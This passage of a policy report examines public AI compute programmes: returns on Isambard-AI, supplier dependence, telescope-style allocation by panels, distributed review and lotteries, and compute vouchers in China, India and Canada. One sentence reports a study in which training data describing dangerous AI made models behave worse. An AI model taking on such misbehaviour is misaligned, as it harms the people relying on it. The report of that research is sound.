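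Herr gives the first two returns, and the third follows from the same figures. The lower benefits also leave out a notional value for publications and citations. The return in the third row is too low, because it includes the cost of the grants but leaves out most of what they produced. The return in the second row is probably too high, because some of the remaining benefits come from students who learned to use the machine and companies that worked with its researchers, and grants helped pay for that work too.

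Herr calls the valuation of academic research "inherently difficult" and gives a 90 percent range of £4.6 to £24.1. The six-pound estimate for AI compute should have at least as wide a range, since Isambard-AI had been fully open for less than 18 months when the estimate was published, and most of the benefits included must lie in the future. Even if six pounds is right, it doesn't show that compute was the best use of the money. Research grants without a new supercomputer might have earned a similar return, and about half of the AI researchers surveyed by Gelles and colleagues would have spent extra money on people first.

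### Europe's AI Factories and California's CalCompute

The European Union's AI Factories focus more on companies. Each one combines a supercomputer with training, data and technical help, and the EU had chosen 19 of them by October 2025. Start-ups and small firms can apply for free computing time, with up to 5,000 GPU-hours for beginners, up to 50,000 for more experienced users, and more for large projects. The EU's supercomputing body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, pays up to half the cost of buying a machine, and the participating countries pay the rest. This funding is more secure than NAIRR's donations, but each government also has an interest in getting a machine at home.

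CalCompute is at a much earlier stage. A California law of September 2025, best known for its safety rules for leading AI developers, also creates a consortium to design a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California. The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027. That part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it, so the state has announced a public cluster without committing the money to build it.

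### Dependence on suppliers

Critics often argue that public compute strengthens the companies it should counterbalance. The AI Now Institute and the research group Data & Society argued in 2021, when NAIRR was still an idea, that a resource built on commercial clouds would give cloud providers more business and influence over research. Users would write their software for one company's cloud, students would learn its tools, and switching later would be expensive.

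Companies donate some of NAIRR's computing credits. That answers the complaint that public money subsidizes suppliers, but it makes the dependence on them worse, because a donor can leave more easily than a contractor can. In its call for proposals, NSF also describes the suppliers' technical representatives as "directly involved in the allocation and utilization" of their companies' resources. This may be harmless, since somebody has to check that a project will run on a given system, but it is awkward for a researcher who wants to test a donor's products. A rule that only public staff decide on such projects would add little burden.

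Owning the machines reduces dependence on cloud providers but not on chipmakers. AIRR's official partners include AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia, all American. Ownership alone therefore doesn't address the warning about reliance on a handful of foreign technology companies reported in *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI* (Koopman, 2026). It does give the operator control over who uses the machine and where the data goes. Prima Mente, for example, needed British-run compute because it works with sensitive patient records from the National Health Service. The programme may not continue to rely only on owned machines, since the government added a "cloud access call" to *AI Research Resource* (2026) in July 2026.

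Isambard-AI has also supported outside scrutiny that a university group with four GPUs would struggle to carry out. Geodesic Research, working with the UK AI Security Institute, used it to train language models from scratch and found that stories about dangerous AI in the training data made models behave worse. Stories about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect, even at only 0.1 percent of the training data.

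The difficulty with this criticism is that more independence costs more public money. The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* reports that hardware costs and user numbers are growing faster than public investment, and it recommends more partnerships with vendors. A programme that refused all corporate help would serve fewer people unless its government paid the difference. A reasonable compromise is to own enough hardware for sensitive or critical work and rent the rest from several suppliers, while keeping users' software portable.

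### Whether public compute can reach the frontier

The other main criticism is that these programmes are too small to matter at the frontier. They are small on present figures. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could do a year of Isambard-AI's work in a little over a day. Isambard-AI ranked eleventh in the world in November 2025 and fifteenth a year later, but the ranking leaves out most company clusters. Even a twentyfold expansion would give AIRR only about 125,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than half as many as there are in one data centre that Anthropic has agreed to rent from xAI.

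The Tony Blair Institute argues that Britain "cannot and should not" join the race to train frontier models, because it lacks the money, land and energy, and that a country can also stay competitive by using AI throughout society. This argument is a good one if public compute is meant to support ordinary research. The median foundation-model paper used four GPUs, so a few thousand chips can help many research groups. The argument is weaker if public scientists are supposed to repeat what the leading companies do, because some questions about the largest models may not be answerable at a smaller scale.

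A public programme could get closer by giving most of its machine to one project. Three months on all of Isambard-AI would provide about 12 million GPU-hours, twelve times Prima Mente's award, but everyone else would have to wait. The European Commission has instead proposed building "AI gigafactories", much bigger sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It expects private investors to supply much of the money, and they will want a return, so less of the compute is likely to be free.

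## Choosing among applicants: lessons from telescopes and supercomputers

Astronomers and supercomputer users have shared scarce machines for decades, and a programme that allocates GPU-hours can learn from them. *Telescope time without tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) reports that applicants to leading telescopes typically ask for five or ten times as many nights as are available. *Use of accounting concepts to study research* (Stewart, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reports that demand for XSEDE's computing time was also several times supply. To allocate time, the organisations that run such machines use expert panels, have applicants review one another, draw lots, offer quick small awards or charge a price. Most combine two or more of these methods.

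### Expert panels

The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs several large telescopes in Chile, receives about 900 proposals every six months and divides them by subject among 13 panels of six astronomers. Each panellist reads every proposal sent to the panel, typically about 70, and grades it from 1 (outstanding) to 5. Staff rescale the grades so that harsh and generous panellists count equally, and set aside the lowest-ranked proposals. The panels then meet, discuss the rest and vote in secret.

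The result depends heavily on who sits on the panel. Patat (2018), in *Peer-review under review*, analysed the grades that ESO referees gave to about 15,000 proposals over eight years, before their panels met. When one referee put a proposal in the top quarter, another referee on the same panel agreed only about a third of the time. For two panels of six, agreement on the top quarter was about 55 percent, and for proposals in the middle it was about 33 percent. Pure chance would give 25 percent. (The figures for panels of six come from a statistical model, which Patat checked against real data for groups of three.)

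If 100 proposals compete for 25 places, a second, equally qualified panel would choose about 14 of the same winners and 11 different ones. Panels do much better than chance at spotting the best and worst proposals, but their choices in the middle are already close to a lottery. Meetings may help, though discussion can also make a panel's members agree more with each other without making them agree more with another panel.

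Panels also give a few people a lot of work. Merrifield once had three weeks to assess 113 ESO proposals. At 20 minutes each, the assessments would take a full working week, not counting meetings.

### Applicants as reviewers

Merrifield and Saari, an astronomer and a mathematician who studies voting, proposed sharing the work among the applicants themselves. This is now called distributed peer review. Their version has three steps:

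1. Each applicant receives a number of rival proposals, *m*, from the same subfield. They rank them in the order they think the whole community would, whatever their own preferences. Anyone who misses the deadline forfeits their own proposal.
2. The organisers turn each ranking into points. The top proposal gets *m* − 1 points, the next gets *m* − 2, and the last gets none. Adding up the points gives an overall list. (Voting theorists call this a Borda count.)
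3. The organisers compare each reviewer's ranking with the order of the same proposals on the overall list. They move good reviewers' own proposals a few places up and bad reviewers' a few places down.

The last step is there because applicants could otherwise gain by ranking a strong rival at the bottom. Merrifield and Saari suggest scoring each reviewer like this:

Q = 1 − (total difference in rank) ÷ (*m*² ÷ 2, rounded down)

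Suppose a reviewer gets four proposals, and the overall list ranks them A, B, C, D. The reviewer's score runs from 0 for the exact reverse of that order to 1 for the same order. A reviewer who tries to push A down by ranking them B, C, D, A is three places out on A and one place out on each of the others. That makes six places out of a possible eight, for a score of 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. Merrifield and Saari suggest moving reviewers' own proposals up if they score above 0.6 and down if they score below 0.3, by as many as ten places in a list of 100. Overtaking one rival gains only one place, so this kind of cheating is likely to lose more places than it gains.

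A simulation tested the idea with 100 applicants and referees who could not tell apart proposals within ten places of each other. Eight reviews per applicant were enough to reduce the error in the final list to about the referees' uncertainty. When 10 percent of referees ranked at random and another 5 percent deliberately reversed their rankings, the scores still separated the three groups of referees fairly well.

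The bonus rewards agreement, so a reviewer who sees merit that others miss will also score badly. Merrifield and Saari worried about "conservative mediocrity" and suggested telling all reviewers to favour exciting, speculative projects. That helps only if each reviewer expects the others to follow the instruction. Reviewers also don't discuss the proposals, so one who knows that somebody did the same experiment in 1982 can't warn the rest.

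ALMA, a radio telescope array in Chile, adopted the scheme in 2021 without the bonus. Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process*, point out that the bonus could penalise honest differences of opinion. More than 1,000 reviewers ranked proposals in sets of ten, covering 1,497 of the 1,735 submitted. They returned 99.7 percent of the sets on time, and ALMA rejected only one proposal because of missing reviews. Applicants found 73 percent of the comments helpful and rated students' comments about as highly as senior researchers'. They mainly complained that some comments were poor and that reviewers often disagreed widely. The threat of losing their own proposals evidently gets applicants to submit reviews on time, but it gives them less reason to write the reviews carefully.

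Distributed review spreads the work around more than it reduces it. ALMA's reviewers wrote nearly 15,000 reviews. In the previous main round, two years earlier, panels had more proposals to assess, but their 158 members, with about 75 proposals each, could have done at most about 12,000 readings, so growth in applications doesn't explain the increase. The panellists did, however, also have to attend meetings. The new process wasn't especially quick either, as results came 15 weeks after the deadline.

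*Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods. At ESO, 172 volunteers had their proposals assessed by distributed review as well as by the usual panels, and the distributed reviews did not affect who got telescope time. Two randomly drawn groups of three reviewers agreed on about 40 percent of the top quarter of proposals, the same as two groups of three ESO panellists. Applicants therefore seem to be as consistent as chosen experts. Both groups could still be wrong, since they could share the same prejudices, and the trial did not test which method picks projects that lead to better science.

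### Hiding applicants' names

Reviewers may favour people they have heard of. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which allocates time on the Hubble telescope, tried to prevent this in 2018 with dual-anonymous review, in which applicants and reviewers don't know each other's identities. Aloisi and Reid (2020), in *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession*, report that before the change, 19 percent of women's proposals and 23 percent of men's succeeded. In the first anonymous round, 8.7 percent of women's proposals and 8.0 percent of men's succeeded.

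Luck is unlikely to explain why men had done better every year from 2001 to 2017. But a lead of 0.7 points in a single round could easily be luck, so it is only weak evidence that anonymity solved the problem.

The newer James Webb telescope has used anonymous proposals from the start. Williams (2026), in *An update to 'Allocating time on scientific platforms in outer space'*, studied all 1,208 observing programmes accepted in its first five yearly rounds. Overall, the lead scientist's gender made no clear difference to the hours awarded, but men received about a fifth more time than women for work beyond our galaxy and somewhat less for work within it. Scientists who had already led a Webb programme received nearly a fifth more time than comparable newcomers, and those based in the United States received about a seventh more than those elsewhere.

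Williams suggests that reviewers may be able to guess who is applying, because proposals can cite earlier programmes by number. Experienced users may also simply propose bigger projects. Since the data cover only successful proposals, they can't show whether newcomers were more likely to be rejected.

Hiding applicants' names would do little to help newcomers to compute if reviewers also gave credit for experience with GPUs, as they do in Britain's largest open competition for AI compute.

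### Quick small awards in ACCESS

ACCESS, the American scheme that replaced XSEDE, has four tiers and requires more paperwork for bigger requests. Explore, the smallest tier, requires only an abstract, Discover a one-page description, and Accelerate three to five pages, which members of a review committee read. Decisions on all three usually come within two weeks. Successful applicants get half of their credits at the start and can claim the other half after reporting on their progress. Requests for the top tier, Maximize, have no upper limit and go to a full panel that meets twice a year.

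As under XSEDE, a formula cuts the panel's recommended awards when they total more than the supply. It cuts large awards by a larger percentage than small ones and gives some priority to projects with NSF grants.

Graduate students at American institutions can lead projects in the two smallest tiers, subject to security rules. But use is still very concentrated. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact shares behind Allen and Taufer's figures. The most research-intensive universities had 70.8 percent of users and 77.3 percent of computing use. They therefore had about 1.4 times as much computing per user as everyone else, so most of the imbalance comes from how many of the users they have rather than how much each user gets. Differences between individuals are far larger. In the first 16 months of ACCESS, a tenth of the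 users of its main computing clusters used about 90 percent of the computing time.

Easier applications could do little to change this, because most of the computing goes to the top tier. The rules also favour researchers who already have money, since they can have a separate project for each grant they hold, while those without a grant can have only one. Reviewers of larger requests check whether the team has enough staff to do the work, which is sensible but counts against small colleges. Some fields also need far more computing than others. Stewart and colleagues cite research showing that XSEDE's heaviest users tended to come from fields with a long history of supercomputing, such as astronomy and physics.

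White and colleagues also found that the number of research leaders using the clusters stayed flat for ten years while the number of users rose, mostly because existing groups added graduate students. Only the last 16 months of those data come from ACCESS, so they are weak evidence of whether its simpler tiers will eventually help.

None of this proves that the allocation is unfair. If compute should go to those whose work needs the most, we would expect a few very heavy users. To judge the allocation by merit or by priority to the worst off, we would need to know who was turned away and who never applied.

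The most successful way to reach more people has been through "science gateways", websites where researchers can run a particular kind of analysis without managing a supercomputer. In the same 16 months, gateways served about 35,000 people, three times as many as used the clusters directly, with only 3 percent of the computing. Gateways suit a biologist with a standard question, but not someone who wants to train a new kind of model.

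### Britain's AI open access call

AIRR has tiers too. The Gateway route offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours for three months and welcomes first-time users, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The Gateway maximum is more than twice what the teaching college in the earlier example requested. Rapid Access gives smaller firms 20,000 hours. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes both as rolling calls with prompt decisions.

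The big competition is the *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July 2026. It offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of what the machine can supply in a year, for science in fields such as medicine, fusion and materials. Applicants could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, and the largest award would keep 160 chips running for a year. The total could cover 160 of the smallest awards or five of the largest.

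The selection goes as follows:

1. UKRI checks that each application is eligible and on topic.
2. Each applicant reviews up to five others and gives them one to five stars. *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* recommends at least 250 words of comments and allows three to four weeks. UKRI automatically rejects the applications of people who miss the deadline, and it can also reject those of people who repeatedly give scores without good reasons.
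3. UKRI sorts the applications into three tiers. The top tier has first claim on the compute, and officials draw lots within it if there isn't enough to go round.
4. Officials draw lots among the middle tier until the compute runs out. The bottom tier gets nothing.

Partial randomisation means drawing lots only among applications that have passed a quality bar. Patat's results support using it for the middle tier, where expert panels barely agree. With about five reviews per application, AIRR's scores are probably no more precise than those of an ESO panel. A lottery also prevents reviewers from deciding close cases on the fame of the applicant's university, but it doesn't save much work because the reviews have to come first.

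AIRR deals with dishonest reviewing differently from Merrifield and Saari. UKRI's *AIRR access* (2025), written for an earlier call, acknowledges the concern that applicants may give "tactically lower scores" to rivals. UKRI therefore divides applications into pools, and nobody reviews the pool that contains their own. Each pool also has its own share of the compute, so reviewers can't free up hours for their own projects by marking down those in another pool. The drawback is that an applicant in a strong pool may lose to projects that are better than the winners in a weak one.

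ALMA still sends its largest requests to panels, but AIRR uses distributed review even for awards that would take more than a sixth of the budget. Requests above, say, 500,000 hours would be worth the extra effort of an expert panel, since there can't be many of them and each one displaces several smaller projects.

The lottery can also favor small projects when requests vary in size. Suppose a pool has 800,000 GPU-hours left for its middle tier, which contains one request for 700,000 hours and six for 100,000 each. Officials draw the projects in random order and skip any that no longer fit. The large project wins only if it comes up first or second, a 29 percent chance, while each small project has a 76 percent chance. That may be a good outcome because it spreads the compute more widely, but equally good proposals don't get an equal chance. Separate draws for large and small projects would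 let officials choose how to divide the compute between them.

UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* lets each applicant lead only one application but sets no limit on applications from one organisation. A university with 40 eligible groups can therefore submit 40 applications, while a small college might submit only one. This gives large institutions more chances in the draw, though it doesn't overload the system, because each extra application brings an extra reviewer.

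One of the four criteria is "previous use of GPU compute", along with evidence that the research can't progress without more. A group that has never used a large machine could waste a million hours, but this criterion means that reviewers treat past access as part of merit. The Gateway route partly makes up for this by letting newcomers build a record. Under the *AIRR Innovator route UKRI guidance*, applicants for a middle-sized tier were expected to have used a Gateway award already, and anyone who hadn't could treat the first month as a trial. A trial month is fairer to newcomers than a lower score and prevents wasted computing time just as well.

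### The cost of choosing

*FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Britain shares out research computing, found that reviewing applications holds facilities back more than a lack of hardware does. The evidence is thin, as it comes from interviews with seven organisations, including operators of national machines, and a survey with ten responses. Operators said that allocation reviews took 60 to 100 person-hours. DiRAC, a computing service for physicists and astronomers, assesses about 67 applications a round and judges the science and the computing plan separately. If those hours cover a round of that size, each application takes about an hour to an hour and a half. That isn't much, but the whole cycle takes months.

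The AIRR call had a much tighter timetable, with the first projects due to start five and a half weeks after the deadline.

Small requests should get less scrutiny because reviewing them costs more relative to the value of the award. Suppose each application takes reviewers roughly ten hours at £50 an hour, and one in four succeeds. Reviewing then costs £2,000 per award. Isambard-AI costs about 94p per GPU-hour, so a 10,000-hour award is worth £9,400, and reviewing would add 21 percent to its cost. For an award of 1.4 million hours, it would add about 0.15 percent. Zachariadis and colleagues therefore recommend a rapid-access tier.

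Organisers can also save time by having software screen applications first. According to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026), AI rejected half the applications from cybersecurity researchers before any person had read them. Whether that was fair depends on how many good proposals it rejected, which the organisers could estimate by having people read a random sample of the rejected applications. AIRR forbids its own reviewers to use generative AI, mainly to keep applications confidential.

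Funders also can't judge from reviewing applications whether people use their awards well. Facilities usually measure the hours a user reserves rather than the useful work done, so there is little penalty for asking for too much. DiRAC makes credits expire every quarter and investigates when small projects use less than 50 percent of their award or large ones less than 80 percent. This discourages hoarding, though it may also encourage pointless jobs at the end of the quarter.

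After applicants win computing hours, the queue determines when their jobs run. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated a busy machine using patterns from a real American cluster. Jobs waited an average of 113 minutes under first come, first served, and 81 minutes under a rule that took job size into account. The gap in relative delay between the best-served and worst-served accounts also shrank from 102 to 17. A programme could therefore choose its winners carefully and still treat them very unequally through its queue settings.

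### Price

Public programmes usually give research time away, but some use a limited kind of market to allocate it. ACCESS users exchange credits for time on particular machines, and White and colleagues note that operators can raise the exchange rate to manage demand. Users who don't need the busiest machine then have a reason to use another. If everyone in a tier starts with the same number of credits, this rations time by how much people want it without favouring the rich.

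AIRR's open access call charges companies indirectly. Compute can make up at most 70 percent of a small firm's costs for industrial research, and at most 45 percent for developing a product. A small firm that receives £70,000 worth of compute for research therefore has to spend at least £30,000 of its own on the project. This discourages frivolous requests, but it also excludes firms that can't find the money. (Universities don't have to contribute.)

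### Which rule serves which standard

| Rule | Standard it serves best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Merit | Heavy work for a few people, and little agreement on middling proposals |
| Distributed peer review | Merit | No discussion, and rivals see one another's plans |
| Lottery above a quality bar | Equal shares, in the form of equal chances | Ignores differences in need |
| Quick small awards | Equal shares, up to a limit | Too small for large training runs |
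| Formula that trims awards | Need | Rewards inflated requests |
| Credits with varying exchange rates | Equal shares, if everyone starts with the same credits | Helps only people who know how to use the machines |
| Market price | None of the four | Favours applicants with money |

None of these rules is designed to put the worst-off applicants first. Quick small awards come closest, because they remove the obstacles that matter most to newcomers, but well-equipped laboratories can apply for them too. To go further, a programme could set aside part of its budget for applicants with little compute of their own, or give them two tickets in the lottery. The second ticket would do little to lower the quality of the winning projects, since everyone in the draw would already have met the same standard.

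Zachariadis and colleagues' respondents disagreed about what "fair" means, and some had standards beyond these four, such as national priorities or returns proportional to what each funder paid. A better selection procedure can't settle that disagreement, so a programme should state which standard it uses in each tier.

### Where telescopes mislead

Astronomers compete for the same few telescopes and can't buy their own equivalent of the James Webb Space Telescope. Merit is a natural standard for awarding telescope time because applicants have roughly the same alternatives. When a computing programme rejects applicants, a rich laboratory can use its own GPUs or rent some, while a poor one may have to end its project. An award also makes less difference to a rich laboratory that would have done the work anyway. Computing programmes therefore have a better reason than observatories to ask what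 resources applicants already have.

Reviewers can check a request for telescope time more easily than a request for compute. A star's brightness largely determines how long a telescope must observe it, so an experienced reviewer can tell if a request is too long. The compute needed to train a model depends on choices the team can change. In Khandelwal and colleagues' example, tuning more than halved the training time. A reviewer without expertise in such tuning could approve far too many hours.

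Telescope time produces data that others, including losing applicants, can eventually use. Webb teams can keep their data to themselves for a year at most, and 13 percent of the programmes that Williams studied gave up that right entirely. A company that trains a model on public compute, however, may keep the model private. Requiring recipients to release data or results would spread the benefits more widely, although openness carries risks for some models.

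Sharing proposals is also less risky in astronomy than in AI. Kerzendorf and colleagues note that distributed review makes a leak more likely because more people see the proposals (167 in their trial, compared with 78 on the ordinary panels). In an AI call open to business, a reviewer may work for a direct competitor of the applicant. The AIRR call also covers fields as far apart as quantum technology and medicine, so its reviewers may know less about each other's work than astronomers do.

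Observatories also know what their users are doing, because staff point the telescope at the target in the approved proposal. An image of a galaxy is hard to misuse, but a GPU can run almost anything once a user has logged in. Peer reviewers can judge whether a project is good science, but their scores don't show who will use the account or whether those users will keep to the plan.

Finally, an observatory that turns someone down has nothing else to offer, while a compute programme can give them money to rent chips elsewhere.

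## Compute vouchers

A government can issue compute vouchers without owning a supercomputer, because recipients choose among approved private suppliers. So far, vouchers have gone mainly to companies, along with some universities and research institutes.

China has used vouchers more widely than any other country covered here. Chengdu began issuing them in 2023. By early 2024, at least 17 cities had promised start-ups vouchers worth between $140,000 and $280,000 each, according to PYMNTS's *China Offers 'Computing Vouchers' to Small AI Startups*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report.

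### How Shenzhen's vouchers work

Shenzhen, a technology centre in southern China, subsidises the rental of chips for training large models and testing the results. Its 2024 AI policy allows for up to 500 million yuan (about $70 million) of vouchers a year. The scheme has four steps:

1. Cloud companies apply to become approved suppliers. A guide from Shenzhen's Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau (2025) requires a telecoms licence, a system that logs how much computing each customer uses, and a capacity of at least 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or roughly 300 H100s.
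2. A company, university or research institute in the city signs a contract with an approved supplier and applies for a voucher. The bureau's guide for applicants (2025) sets a minimum bill of 500,000 yuan a year. The voucher covers up to 50 percent of the contract, or 60 percent for companies less than a year old, and each applicant can get up to 10 million yuan a year.
3. The applicant uses the chips and pays its own share of the bill.
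4. The supplier claims the rest from the city. Under the bureau's redemption rules (2026), it has to submit invoices, proof that the user paid, records of the computing and evidence of what the training produced. The bureau commissions a check, publishes the proposed payment for comment and then pays.

On a contract worth 4 million yuan, the user pays 2 million and the supplier waits for the other 2 million. The annual budget could cover 50 of the largest vouchers or 2,000 of the smallest.

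A voucher that halves the price of compute doesn't help a laboratory that can't pay the rest. Most academics in the 2024 survey had no cloud budget, and few would have met Shenzhen's minimum bill. The scheme gives new companies a slightly better rate, but it mostly helps organisations that already spend a fair amount on AI.

### Who has to pay first

Other Chinese schemes differ in what they subsidise and how long recipients wait for the money. Shenzhen's Industry and Information Technology Bureau (2026) issues separate vouchers for using finished models, as does Beijing E-Town (2026), a development zone in the capital. In the inland province of Jiangxi, the Development and Reform Commission's *Measures for Computing Vouchers* (2026) took effect in August.

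| Scheme | What it subsidises | Maximum public share | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen compute vouchers | Renting chips for training and testing | 50%, or 60% for new companies | The user pays its share and the supplier waits for the rest |
| Shenzhen model vouchers | Use of finished models | 30% | The user pays and claims a refund, normally every quarter |
| Beijing E-Town model vouchers | Use of finished models | 65% | The subsidy comes off the price at once |
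| Jiangxi compute vouchers | Renting chips | 20% | The user pays and claims a refund once a year |

Beijing E-Town launched its platform, which runs on JD Cloud technology, in July 2026. A company buys access to models through a single website, and the system deducts the subsidy each time the company uses a model. A small business with little cash might prefer this to a larger subsidy that arrives a year later.

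Jiangxi's users don't know how large their refund will be, because the province lowers the percentage if valid claims exceed the year's budget. For example, if claims at the full 20 percent came to 16 million yuan and the budget was 10 million, the province could refund only 12.5 percent of each bill. This protects the budget, but a company can't rely on the full subsidy when it decides whether to start a project.

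Model vouchers suit businesses that want to use AI without training it. In 2026, Shenzhen made its vouchers easier to get by halving the minimum bill to 500,000 yuan and dropping expert review of applications. The vouchers cover only models registered with China's internet regulator, so they also steer customers towards state-approved suppliers.

### India and Canada

India's government subsidises the use of chips owned by private cloud companies. The companies bid to supply them, and approved start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies rent them through an official portal. In March 2025 the government told the upper house of parliament that the average price was ₹115 per GPU-hour and that it would pay up to 40 percent (Rajya Sabha, 2025). With the full subsidy, a user would pay ₹69 per GPU-hour.

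PIB, the government's press office, has since advertised more than 38,000 GPUs at ₹65 an hour. The personal website veda.ng, which compiles official documents on the programme, points out that this is close to the price of the entry-level chips. The lowest bid for an H100 was ₹153 an hour on demand, or about ₹92 (roughly a dollar) after a 40 percent discount.

Sources disagree about how much companies training large models pay for compute. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government covers their whole bill. But veda.ng cites press reports that Sarvam AI, one of the companies chosen to build an Indian language model, had a subsidy of ₹987 million towards a bill of ₹2.47 billion, or about 40 percent. The bill was for 4,096 H100s over six months, which comes to about ₹138 per GPU-hour. That is close to the bid prices, so the figure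 is plausible. The government may also receive a 1 to 2 percent stake in the company in return, which would give taxpayers a share of any success.

Canada's C$300 million AI Compute Access Fund reimburses companies for up to two-thirds of the cost of compute in Canada and up to half of the cost abroad, according to the *Program Guide* (2025) from ISED, the federal industry department. Support for foreign compute ends in March 2027. Applicants must have fewer than 500 employees and either have revenue or have raised a substantial round of venture capital. Eligible costs run from C$100,000 to C$5 million. The department can later ask for the money back if a project offers less benefit to Canada.

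The two rates give Canadian data centres a large advantage. If a foreign supplier charges C$1,000, the user pays C$500 after the subsidy. A Canadian supplier could charge C$1,500 for the same work and the user would still pay C$500. Some of the extra public money could therefore go to higher prices instead of more computing. (American cloud companies can qualify as Canadian suppliers if they have a registered company and keep the computing and data in Canada.)

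The fund was also slow. It closed its call for applications in July 2025 and aimed to decide within 90 working days, or by about early December. The Government of Canada (2026) announced the first 44 projects in May 2026, more than nine months after applications closed. They received C$66 million, an average of C$1.5 million each.

### How much of the subsidy buyers keep

A subsidy increases demand, which can push up the price of compute. If the price rises, sellers receive some of the benefit even if the government pays every yuan to buyers. How buyers and sellers share the benefit depends on the elasticities of supply and demand. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase the amount they offer when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, written here as a positive number, is the percentage by which buyers reduce the amount they want after the same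 price rise.

Suppose the government subsidises every buyer by a small amount *s* per GPU-hour, and the price that sellers receive rises by *r*. Buyers are then better off by *s* − *r*. Sellers increase supply in proportion to *r*, and buyers increase demand in proportion to *s* − *r*. The market balances when the two increases match:

supply elasticity × *r* = demand elasticity × (*s* − *r*)

Solving this gives

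buyers' share of the subsidy = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If the supply elasticity is 0.25 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers keep 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20 percent, of the subsidy. With a starting price of $2 and a subsidy of 20 cents, the price rises to $2.16. Buyers pay $1.96 after the subsidy, so they save 4 cents and sellers gain 16 cents.

These elasticities are assumptions, not measurements of the compute market. They describe a market in which sellers can't add chips quickly.

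The formula is also accurate only for small subsidies. If the government paid half of everyone's bill and the elasticities stayed constant, the market price would rise by about 74 percent and buyers would pay only 13 percent less than before.

Vouchers help their recipients more than a subsidy for all buyers would, because most buyers don't get them. If recipients account for a tenth of demand, the same 20-cent subsidy raises the price by a tenth as much, or 1.6 cents. Recipients pay about $1.82 and keep 92 percent of the subsidy, while everyone else pays about $2.02.

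In this example, nearly four-fifths of the recipients' extra computing would come from customers without vouchers. In a market of 1,000 GPU-hours, recipients would go from 100 hours to 109.2, while other buyers would go from 900 to 892.8. Sellers would supply only 2 more hours in total.

Sellers still gain about 80 cents for every dollar the government spends, the same as when it subsidises everyone, but most of the gain now comes from the higher prices that customers without vouchers pay. A government may be happy with this result if those customers are large companies, but probably shouldn't be if they are universities that didn't qualify.

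The relevant share is the recipients' share of the market where they can spend their vouchers. If a city accepts only a few local suppliers, recipients could make up half of those suppliers' demand. With the same elasticities, they would then keep 60 percent of the subsidy instead of 92 percent.

### Vouchers and scarcity

Charlie Chai, an analyst at the research group 86Research, said the Chinese vouchers help with cost but "will not help with the scarcity of the resources". Scarcity was a serious problem in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China provides 'computing vouchers' for AI startups to train large language models*. American export rules had restricted sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance then limited how many they rented out, keeping them for their own use and for important clients.

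Chai's objection is right when the supply of chips is fixed. In the example above, if the supply elasticity were zero, every extra hour a recipient got would come from someone else. A start-up is even worse off if suppliers ration chips instead of raising prices, because a voucher doesn't help a customer the supplier has decided not to serve.

Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* reports that some Chinese data centres were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that Shanghai had set aside 600 million yuan for vouchers covering up to 80 percent of rental fees. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* attributes the idle capacity to speculative building and competition between local governments.

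An owner with idle chips can serve more customers without raising prices much. If the supply elasticity were 4 instead of 0.25, buyers would keep 80 percent of a subsidy given to everyone, and most of the extra computing that voucher recipients use would come from added supply.

The same voucher can work well for one kind of chip and badly for another. A city could do more good with vouchers that cover a higher percentage of the cost of otherwise idle machines than with a flat rate, provided the idle chips suit the work. A start-up that needs thousands of connected high-end chips can't replace them with spare machines scattered across several provinces.

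Vouchers may also increase supply over several years, because a cloud company is more likely to build a data centre if it expects customers who can pay. But export controls limit how much this can increase the supply of the most advanced chips.

### Evidence on use and fraud

There appears to be no published evaluation of the Chinese vouchers, and no public total of how many vouchers recipients have used. Budgets and maximum percentages show what cities have offered, but companies may have claimed far less. Canada's first awards are too recent for results. India has published more, and its figures suggest that making compute cheaper doesn't ensure that people use it.

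According to veda.ng, the *Economic Times* obtained a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers showing that the suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of these to users, who were using 7,418, or 22 percent of the GPUs committed. About two in five of the assigned GPUs were idle. The letter is known only through press reports.

Several people who work with the programme offered explanations in Singh (2026), *India's AI compute race*. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, criticised a seven-day limit on leases, which makes long runs risky to start. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, said that many of the GPUs suit inference better than training frontier models. A larger discount would fix neither problem. Kate also estimated that more than 60 percent of start-ups asking for access want it for inference, so short leases may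 hurt those start-ups less than they hurt groups training models.

It is hard to tell who has benefited most. A minister told parliament in March 2026 that 78 of 190 approved projects were with government entities and 46 with start-ups and small businesses, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). But projects vary widely in size, so these counts don't show how much support each group received. Outlook Business put the subsidies paid at about ₹1.12 billion. If that figure and Sarvam's ₹987 million refer to the same period, Sarvam received about 88 percent of the subsidies.

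The programme has grown since then. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* lists about ₹13.3 billion in allocated subsidies, but much of this must still be unpaid, because IndiaAI had received only about ₹4 billion for all its activities by February 2026.

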